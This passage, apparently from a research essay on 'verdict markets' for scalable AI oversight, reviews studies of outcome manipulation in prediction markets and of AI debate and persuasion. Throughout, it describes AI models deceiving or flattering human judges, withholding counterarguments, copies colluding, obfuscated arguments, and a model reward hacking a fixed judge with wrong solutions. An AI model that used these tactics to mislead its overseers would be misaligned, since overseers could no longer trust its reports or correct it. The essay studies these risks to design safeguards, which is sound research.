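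*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers a way to avoid random choices. Two or more forecasters compete under a zero-sum rule, so one forecaster's gain is another's loss. With a suitable decision rule, the organiser can then always take the best action. This probably helps little if one AI has evidence that its competitors lack, since they wouldn't know when to contradict it.

A verdict market doesn't normally have this problem, because H gives a verdict on every training question whatever M predicts. The problem would arise if developers saved effort by having H test only the updates that M called safe. A false argument that a safe update was dangerous would then prevent the test that could expose the argument as false. Developers could avoid this by giving every update some chance of a test and training M on the tested cases, with more weight on those less likely to be tested. An update with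 a one-in-20 chance would count 20 times, so a few unusual cases could have a large effect on M.

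## Can the trader change the verdict it is betting on?

In a decision market, a false price changes the outcome by changing what the organiser does. A trader may also be able to change the outcome directly, like the software developer who bets on a late delivery and then works slowly. Most markets treat this as cheating, but a verdict market depends on it, because the trader model, Adv, is meant to change what the human judge, H, concludes.

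Adv's reward doesn't depend on whether it changes H's verdict by good means or bad. H might move from 0.50 to 0.80 because Adv pointed out a relevant test result, or because Adv flattered H. If the market model, M, predicts the change, Adv earns 0.30 either way. It seems reasonable to let Adv influence the verdict by giving H evidence about the question, but not by impairing H's judgement or altering the record of what H decided. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in ordinary markets, where any influence on the outcome is unwelcome.

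### Employees who bet on their own project

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a firm whose employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. Each employee can also spend effort to help or hinder the project, depending on which way they bet. The two sides' efforts partly cancel out, so some of the effort on each side is wasted.

The efforts usually don't cancel completely. Suppose two traders are equally averse to risk. The optimist puts the chance of success at 50%, the pessimist puts it at about 6%, and the market price is 20%. In the model, the incentive to interfere grows with the gap between a trader's belief and the price, which is 30 points for the optimist and 14 for the pessimist. If the cost of interfering rises with the square of the effort, the optimist pushes about twice as hard, so the market raises the chance of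 success it was supposed to measure.

A sponsor who asks for a forecast and knows which outcome is better can choose payments that don't reward sabotage. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call such payments principal-aligned, where the principal is the sponsor. The ordinary quadratic score is not principal-aligned. A forecaster who honestly reports a 30% chance of success expects a score of 0.79, but if she first sabotages the project so that the chance falls to 10% and then reports that honestly, she expects 0.91.

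Suppose the sponsor instead pays 2r − r² if the project succeeds and −r² if it fails, where r is the stated probability. The forecaster still does best by reporting honestly, and her expected payment is now q², where q is the true chance of success. If she sabotaged the project and cut its chance of success from 30% to 10%, her expected payment would fall from 0.09 to 0.01.

This doesn't carry over to a market scoring rule, which pays each trader the difference between two scores. Under the same formula, a trader who lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.8 gains 0.17 if the project fails and loses 0.03 if it succeeds, so she would like it to fail. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Shi et al., 2023) shows that to remove such incentives, a sponsor with n forecasters may have to pay up to n times as much as if nobody could influence the outcome.

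The bigger obstacle in a verdict market is that developers don't know in advance whether H should answer "yes" or "no", so they can't write a formula that always favours the better outcome.

*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about corporate markets. In its model, two employees choose each week whether to work hard on a project, and they trade on its success as they go. If hard work itself leaves them better or worse off by an amount within a suitable range, both report honestly and do the same amount of work as they would without the market. If it leaves them neither better nor worse off, they may slack off and misreport. Adv is close to this last case, since a misleading sentence takes no more effort to write than an informative one. Developers would have to create a disadvantage to deception themselves, for example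 by penalising it when a checker finds it.

### When the judge also trades

A market is easier to corrupt if the people who settle it can bet on it. Chakraborty and Das study this in a game with two players, Alice and Bob, who each have a private opinion about something, such as whether a course instructor is good. Their game has two stages:

1. Alice trades in an LMSR market that opens at 0.50. Bob may then trade too, or he may not turn up.
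2. Both vote on the instructor. The contract pays the share of votes that are favourable, which is 0, one half or 1.

Alice always votes for profit, and Bob does too if he trades. Otherwise, he votes honestly. Once Alice has raised the price, she gains from a favourable vote, so she votes that way whatever she thinks of the instructor. Bob can work out her vote from the price and choose his own to suit his bet. The table shows the results with b = 100, assuming that Bob trades.

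| Price Alice sets | Bob's profit if he votes "good" | Bob's profit if he votes "bad" | Alice's profit, given Bob's best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 35.7 | 8.7 | 33.6 |
| 0.80 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 47.0 |
| 0.90 | 10.5 | 51.1 | −51.1 |

Alice wants to raise the price as far as she can, but above 0.80 Bob earns more by voting against her. At 0.80 he earns the same from either vote, and in equilibrium he votes with her. Together they collect 69.3, the most the sponsor can lose. If Alice thinks Bob's opinion is probably unfavourable, she sets the price at 0.20 instead and they both vote "bad".

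These prices show only which way Alice thought Bob leaned. Bob then moves the price to 1 or 0, which matches the vote exactly. But neither vote depended on the voter's own opinion of the instructor.

Alice's price becomes informative if Bob is unlikely to trade, because she then has to predict an honest vote. If she has no idea which way he leans, the chance that he trades must be below 20% under the logarithmic rule. If she is 75% sure that his opinion is favourable, it must be below about 5% under the quadratic rule.

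With many voters, each has less power over the result and less reason to manipulate it. Chakraborty and Das chose two players partly to study a bad case. A verdict market with a single judge concentrates that power further. H normally has no bet to protect, but developers could accidentally create one by paying H a bonus for agreeing with M. H would then have much the same incentives as the Bob who trades. Chakraborty and Das note that Augur, an online prediction market platform, settles its markets by the votes of "reporters" who may also bet on them.

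### Forecasts that change the outcome

M can influence H even if H has nothing to gain. To handle long calculations, Hubinger lets Adv cite M's answers, which H may accept. Researchers call a forecast "performative" if making it changes the probability of the event it predicts.

Scoring rules that reward honesty can also reward manipulation when the forecaster can influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a quadratic score equal to twice the earlier version minus 1. Under this rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.5 if an event has an even chance and 0.82 if its chance is 0.9. The difference doesn't matter if she has no influence, because she can't choose which events she predicts. If she can influence the event, she gains by making it more predictable.

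Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In their formula for this effect, three forecasts are honest, meaning each is correct once readers have reacted to it. The table compares the expected scores of these three forecasts with that of a 100% forecast.

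| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after readers react | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly wrong, and it nearly guarantees a disaster that a forecast of 10% would probably have prevented.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in the bank example can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which another forecast scores better. When they draw the relationship between forecasts and outcomes at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at an extreme. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average error was 0.10, equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability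 by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like by changing the scoring rule, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event. But the necessary rule makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict badly where accuracy matters less. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, which is a problem for the version of the scheme in which M answers open-ended questions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs simple rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in a model that adds audits, but his results also concern yes-or-no events.

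Large markets have some natural protection. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader has only a small weight in the market, the equilibrium price is close to an honest forecast. A small trader can barely move the price, so she has little influence on the event through the price and does best by predicting what will happen. A verdict market lacks this protection because M alone sets the price.

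The way developers train M may matter more than the scoring rule. If they record H's verdicts and then adjust M to fit them, treating each verdict as fixed, the training doesn't reward M for making H more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeating this kind of step leads to honest forecasts. Honest forecasts don't guarantee a good outcome, since M could still settle on an honest forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run.

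*Joint Scoring Rules* lists several ways M could also learn to influence H despite this kind of training. For example, a model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers might also train many models and keep the most accurate, which could favour one that makes people easier to predict.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* uses a hospital example to show why zero-sum competition is needed. The hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, extra care cuts the risk from 90% to 20%. A forecast of 90% is far too high because it triggers the care, and a forecast of 20% is far too low because it prevents the care. The forecaster scores best by stating exactly 70%, which does not trigger the care and so is only 20 points below the actual risk of 90%.

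The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts of the risk. The honest answers are 20% with extra care and 90% without it. But as in any decision market, the hospital can score only the forecast for the option it chooses, and the 90% risk is easier to predict than the 20% risk. The forecaster therefore does best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care and never learns that the claim was false.

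Joint scoring pays each forecaster her own score minus the average score of the others. The hospital judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it. Suppose two forecasters both claim that the risk with extra care is 95%. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital gives the care. Under the quadratic score from the first section, her expected score is 0.84 and her rival's is 0.28, so she gains 0.56 at her rival's expense. Neither forecaster can benefit from steering the hospital towards a more predictable option, because that would raise both scores and leave the difference unchanged.

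*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that in every equilibrium the organiser takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. It also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Treating outcomes alike is useful because the organiser doesn't have to put a numerical value on each one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only one forecaster. The organiser pays her mainly according to how well the decision turns out, and adds an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse action attractive. But the organiser must then measure the value of the result and know the smallest possible difference between any two actions.

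*Joint Scoring Rules* also reports experiments in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately gave models credit for influencing the decision. Without competition, the models' accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the value of the decisions stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and decision value kept rising. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. One version of competition, which compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, did this faster than taking the incentive away.

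The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, and *Joint Scoring Rules* leaves weaker assumptions to future work. Two copies of M that read the same transcripts would have nearly the same information, so joint scoring might stop M from steering H towards whichever check has the most predictable result. It would do much less to stop Adv from deceiving H, because if both copies of M predict the resulting verdict, their scores are equal and neither has an incentive to object.

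### A push in the last ten seconds

Traders have changed the outcome of real contracts on a large scale, according to Dai and colleagues. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin after five minutes is at least as high as at the start. A trader who has bet on the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin just before the close to move the price in favor of the bet.

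Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period rose by about 50%. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract was close to even, which is when pushing the price is most likely to decide the result. About a quarter of the price change reversed within ten seconds of these close finishes, whereas real news about Bitcoin should have had a more lasting effect.

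They then treated the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. The table shows how often the less likely side won.

| Position just before the close | Normal periods | Periods with a large late push for the less likely side |
|---|---|---|
| Close to even | 41% | 65% |
| Other side 90–100% likely to win | 1% | 34% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of deliberate manipulation, because any large late order can change the result, whatever the reason for it. Traders might have been hedging, for example, or offsetting the risk of an earlier bet. Dai and colleagues argue against the hedging explanation, since a nearly decided contract leaves little risk to hedge and a careful hedger would trade gradually.

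Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, about one in 300 of those that traded the contract. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even the rest of the time. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods, and market makers lost $0.6 million. The researchers chose the accounts by their profits, so some of the owners may have been lucky rather than manipulative.

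The strongest evidence comes from a rule change. On 7 August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price instead of a single moment's price, and a week later it extended the average to 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. The burst of late trading largely disappeared, and the large pushes that remained no longer helped the less likely side to win. In the 79 days before the change, 921 suspected manipulators made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. The same accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Any group chosen for its past profits would normally earn less later, but its profits would not normally fall this far.

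A longer contract also seems to help. Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract had the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, but late trading rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price.

### A warm evening at a Paris airport

Unlike the Bitcoin traders, who briefly changed a real price, someone in Paris may have changed only a temperature reading. Polymarket settled bets on the city's highest daily temperature using readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, each time producing its highest reading of the day.

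NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who bet $119 on a high temperature for 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account. Bubblemaps, an analytics firm, found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump in temperature. People on online forums suggested that someone had used a lighter or a hair dryer to heat the device.

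France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a formal complaint about tampering, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. In late April, police were still investigating the cause, and nobody had shown that the trader was involved.

NPR also mentions bettors who stood outside the Super Bowl stadium to time the national anthem. They were trying to learn a result, which prediction markets pay people to do, whereas someone who heats a thermometer falsifies the result.

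Polymarket responded by switching to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. That stops anyone from profiting by heating the old sensor, but the new one could have the same weakness. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi, a rival exchange, began using data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather markets in August 2026. An outside data provider removes the exchange's own discretion over the result but doesn't necessarily protect the instruments, since Météo-France was an outside provider too.

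### Delayed, averaged and independent verdicts

Each of these problems has a counterpart in a verdict market:

| Problem in a market | Counterpart in a verdict market | What could help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late push on Bitcoin's price | Text that sways H only briefly | A later verdict, or an average of several | Text that misleads H for good |
| A heated thermometer | Text that impairs H's judgement, or a change to the recorded verdict | Another judge and a record that Adv can't reach | Mistakes that both judges make |
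| A voter with a bet | H gains by agreeing with M | The same pay for H whatever the verdict | Honest mistakes |
| A forecast that causes a bank run | H adopts M's prediction | A verdict before H sees M's prediction | Questions too long for H to judge alone |

Suppose H would settle on 0.35 after careful thought, but Adv's last argument creates a false sense of urgency that pushes H to 0.80. If H gives a verdict immediately, M learns to predict 0.80. If H waits until the next day and the urgency has worn off, M learns to predict 0.35, and Adv no longer earns anything by creating urgency. Averaging one immediate verdict with five later ones would give 0.43.

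Delay protects a person's verdict less reliably than it protects the price of Bitcoin. Other traders can push a price back, but H may have no reason to reconsider. If Adv has convinced H of a false claim that H can't check, all six verdicts will be 0.80. A 15-minute Bitcoin contract gives ordinary trading more time to affect the result, but a longer run in a verdict market could even make things worse, because Adv would write everything that filled the extra time. Developers should therefore put the delay after Adv's last argument and let H use it to investigate.

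H's verdict does have one advantage over the Bitcoin contract. The contract pays everything or nothing, so a tiny change in price can reverse the result. H states a probability, so a small push changes the verdict only slightly. Developers would lose this advantage if they rounded the verdict to "yes" or "no" before training M.

Averaging across several judges can protect against text that exploits one person's weakness. If one judge in five goes to 0.80 and the others stay at 0.35, the average is 0.44. But this protection requires the judges' errors to be independent. Polymarket's Bitcoin price already combined data from many exchanges before August 2026, but traders could apparently still move it because prices on different exchanges follow each other closely. Five judges who read the same transcript may also shift in the same direction, especially if they discuss it before voting.

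A judge who has read none of Adv's arguments is more independent, and comparing that judge's verdict with the verdict of a judge who has read them could reveal tampering, much as comparing weather stations did in Paris. But a large gap could also mean that Adv told the second judge something important and true, and comparing M with a second forecast has the same weakness.

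## Are misleading arguments corrected before the verdict?

A verdict market relies mainly on the trader model, Adv, to correct its own misleading arguments before the human judge, H, gives a verdict, though an independent judge can help reveal that an argument was misleading. This works only if Adv gains from writing the correction and H finds it more convincing than the original argument.

### When a half-truth pays

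A true statement can mislead if the speaker leaves out another one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises the chance to 40%, and a second then lowers it to 20%. The event might be a software update crashing a company's computers. The first fact could be that the update failed a test, and the second that this test often fails even when nothing is wrong.

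Suppose a buyer pays for facts according to how much they seem to improve her forecast, and she sets the payment as soon as she hears them. A seller who knows both facts earns most by mentioning only the failed test. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the gain in logarithmic score as ln 4, or 1.39, for the first fact alone and ln 2, or 0.69, for both. Those figures assume that the event happens. The buyer doesn't know that yet, so she should average over both outcomes using her new belief:

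- Failed test only: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31
- Both facts: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04

The order stays the same, and the half-truth pays about seven times as much as the whole truth.

A suspicious buyer might work out what the seller is leaving out. In the full example, the chance of a crash is 50% if the update failed and the test is reliable. A seller who knew that the test was reliable would say so, because the seller would then earn even more. The buyer could therefore infer from the seller's silence that the test is unreliable, and settle on 20%. But she can do this only if she knows that the test's reliability is in question and that the seller knows the answer. When Adv knows much more than H, H will often be unaware of such questions.

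Hubinger's reward gives Adv a reason to correct the half-truth. If the market model, M, starts at 0.10 and takes each statement at face value, Adv earns 0.30 for reporting the failed test and another 0.20 for then saying that the test is unreliable. But if Adv can make only one more argument, it earns 0.30 for reporting the failed test alone and 0.10 for also saying that the test is unreliable.

### Scoring each message with hindsight

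Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a "marginal value mechanism" that makes the half-truth unprofitable. Several copies of the same AI model write messages in turn, and after each message the human notes what she would now decide. The process stops when the next copy expects to gain nothing by adding a message. The human then scores every message using everything she has learned. Each copy's reward is the value of the decision after its message minus the value of the decision before it, with a deduction for the message that could reflect the time it takes to read.

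For forecasts, this works like a market scoring rule that pays out on the human's final belief. If messages cost nothing, the payments in the software example are:

| What the copies write | First copy earns | Second copy earns |
|---|---|---|
| The failed test, with no reply | 0.31 | 0 |
| The failed test, then the test's unreliability | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both facts in the first message | 0.04 | 0 |

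The second copy gains by supplying the fact that a half-truth leaves out, so the first copy does better to state both facts itself. Hubinger's rule, by contrast, never takes back the reward for a misleading move. The new mechanism also covers choices other than forecasts, such as which plan to adopt, as long as the human can estimate how good each option would be.

The number of copies must have no fixed limit because the payments aren't zero-sum, so a fixed group could collude to increase its total reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect that the possibility of another copy joining and disrupting the collusion would prevent this. That seems less certain when all the copies share the same weights, since the newcomer would share any reluctance to expose other copies. Rewarding each copy only for its own message would work against that reluctance but might not remove it.

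In the equilibrium they describe, the first copy writes a message that no later copy can profitably answer, and all the later copies stay silent. A reply might look profitable at first, but a further reply would defeat it. If several messages meet this standard, the first copy picks the one the human finds most valuable on reading it. In the software example, that message contains both facts.

### When the truth is expensive to defend

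A message that nobody can profitably answer isn't necessarily the most useful one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with a choice between two options, which could be keeping a company's current software and installing an update. The company starts out believing that keeping the software is better by 1 unit of value. In fact, installing the update is better by 1. The AI copies have three possible messages:

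1. The update closes a security hole, so installing looks better. This message is cheap.
2. Some users lost files after installing it, so keeping the old software looks better. This message is also cheap.
3. A long technical analysis shows that the update didn't cause the losses, so installing looks better again. This message costs 100.

If a copy sends the first message, another copy can earn 1 by sending the second. Anyone who then defended the update would gain 1 but lose 100, so nobody does. The first copy predicts that the human will eventually score its message at −1, so it says nothing. The company keeps the old software, although the first message alone would have led it to the right choice.

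Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from a bad equilibrium can't exceed some measure of the cost of defending the correct answer. Such a bound would be useful when a defence costs little, but in this example it would allow a loss of up to 100.

A verdict market doesn't charge for arguments, but a length limit could have the same effect as a charge. If an accusation takes one sentence and the rebuttal needs more room than Adv has left, H will judge the question with the accusation unanswered.

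### When nobody can locate the flaw

A false argument in a debate can also go uncorrected because its flaw is too hard for either debater to find. This is called an "obfuscated argument". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is so hard that some encryption systems rely on that difficulty.

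Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a composite number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the rules make him challenge one range, he will probably choose the wrong one and lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

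Adv could rebut this argument by citing the quick test, if H trusts the test. The harder cases are those where Adv has good reasons to think an argument is wrong but can't express them in a way H would accept.

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

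Alice's reward at each stage equals the profit from trading one contract at Bob's price. If she says his probability is too low, she receives the outcome, 1 or 0, minus that probability, and if she says it is too high, she receives the probability minus the outcome. The human's judgement settles only the last of these bets. The earlier ones depend on whether Bob's probabilities at one level agree with those at the next, and the stakes grow as the debate approaches the human.

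In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each assertion a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably choose a true one, where Bob's error is only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten more, his error falls to about 0.01. She earns very little because she can't find a probability that is far off, and Bob never has to find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can prevent a dishonest Alice from profiting on average without using vastly more computation than she does. But his workload includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims she makes at once. This factor is about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten.

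An honest Alice can win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed, the positive studies won't be in the minority. But if a proof depends on delicate steps, Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about many of them. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers in order to reject false ones that look the same. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later corrected the error.

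The proof also assumes that training finds good strategies for both players. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that a model might avoid certain counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. Training can't reward a reply the model never tries. Their suggested checks include training one debater further while the other stays fixed and seeing whether the fixed one's reward falls. Developers could adapt this to a verdict market by training a separate critic on Adv's old transcripts. If the critic found strong rebuttals that later copies of Adv had never made, those copies might have been withholding them.

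Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong argument that a debate-trained system is safe. One of their remaining assumptions is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough, and experiments can test at least that one.

### Language models playing both roles

The most complete trial of a verdict market so far is *From Competition to Coordination*, in which the same language model played both M and Adv. It tested sixteen models on five sets of questions from four benchmarks. The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday ethical dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge and reasoning (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and two kinds of moral judgement (ETHICS). The table shows the average change in M's accuracy, in percentage points, from its first answer to its last.

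| Questions | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

(The paper gives −1.0 for the GPT models on the justice questions, but its figures for the five individual models average −0.3.)

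Most of the changes were improvements, although accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Medium-sized models generally gained the most. The paper also reports that market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate.

These results show that a model often improves its answers when it reads arguments against them. Some of the gain may come from the extra rounds of reasoning, since the baseline is M's first answer. The experiment relied on prompting, so neither model learned from its rewards. M gave its own opinion instead of predicting a human verdict. The experiment also did not test deceptive traders. Holmes's earlier demonstration did not measure effectiveness.

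### One persuader and no reply

Studies of AI persuasion show what might happen if a misleading argument goes unanswered. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the correct answer on randomly chosen questions and for the wrong answer on the rest.

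| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% |
| Claude argues for the correct answer | 82.4% |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| A person argues for the correct answer | 78.0% |
| A person argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

People agreed with Claude 89% of the time when it was truthful and 46% of the time when it was deceptive. This gap overstates the advantage of truth, because most people would have chosen the correct answer anyway. Claude's arguments roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when they were truthful and roughly halved them when they were deceptive. Adv is rewarded for moving a prediction, so if nobody replied, it could earn about as much by lying as by telling the truth.

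Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the truth's advantage directly, by comparing an AI's score when it argues for the true answer with its score when it argues for the false one. They think this is a better test than the judge's accuracy. A judge who believed everything would be accurate as long as the AI was honest, but would give it no reason to stay honest.

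They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| What the judge sees | Advantage for the truth |
|---|---|
| A debate between two AIs | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| The question alone | 1.24 |
| One AI's argument | 1.23 |
| A conversation with one AI | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The truth had almost the same advantage when a single AI argued as when there was no argument. The quiz results were similar. People working alone chose the correct answer 40 percentage points more often than the wrong one, and Claude persuaded people of the correct answer about 37 points more often than of the wrong one. In both studies, the truth's advantage seems to come mostly from what the judge already knew, so it could disappear on questions where H knows nothing.

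Training an AI to be persuasive may make matters worse. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Further training increased the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changes to their prompts by as much as 27%. Across 466,769 fact-checked claims, the methods that made the models more persuasive also consistently made them less accurate. Adv's training would reward persuasion too, although Adv would also face replies from its later copies.

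Some evidence suggests that people learn to be more careful. In the quiz, agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while agreement with its correct answers did not fall significantly. Among people who stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, agreement with Claude later fell from 73% to 61%. But they caught Claude misleading them on questions where they were already sure of the answer, and H won't be sure of the answer on the questions that matter most.

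### When another AI replies

Judges seem to do better when they hear both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share who chose the correct statement from 41% to 58%. Among people who instead talked to one AI arguing for an assigned answer, the share went from 51% to 49%, not a significant change.

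The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so the comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is. Four in ten were still wrong at the end, and M would learn to predict their mistakes along with their correct answers.

Combining the judges' votes helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before people talked and 62% afterwards. If developers use several judges in a verdict market, it is probably best to collect their verdicts separately.

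A reply doesn't always cancel out misleading presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or fix an early impression in the reader's mind. The facts of the story stayed the same, and the other side still argued its case. The changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

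The size of this effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical arguments might have less effect. They also told the models which tricks to use, whereas Adv would have to discover them during training.

Only 30% of the judges could identify the side with the manipulated style. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others were right 46% of the time. Asking H to list the evidence before giving a verdict might therefore help, although people who notice physical evidence may just be better at solving mysteries.

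Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). If first impressions are this strong, a correction from Adv may not fully undo a misleading argument's effect on H. But each story had the same speaking order in every version, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the two stories where the correct side spoke first and the two where it spoke second.

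### AI models as judges

Developers may want an AI to stand in for H, since training could require far more verdicts than people can provide. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

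In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic said whether it agreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

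In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense. Developers could first use problems with known answers to test whether their proposed judge checks objections.

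The judges in these experiments could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so they never had to assess an objection based on private evidence.

A less adversarial exchange than debate may work better for weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreements step by step instead of competing. The weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate on average than with debate, but two stronger groups were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. These results come from one pair of consultants.

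### Training against a fixed judge

Most of these experiments tested models without training them further. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training gives a model many chances to learn a judge's weaknesses. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout training and had no access to the correct answers.

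When the model worked alone, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then also trained the same model to act as a critic, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
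|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

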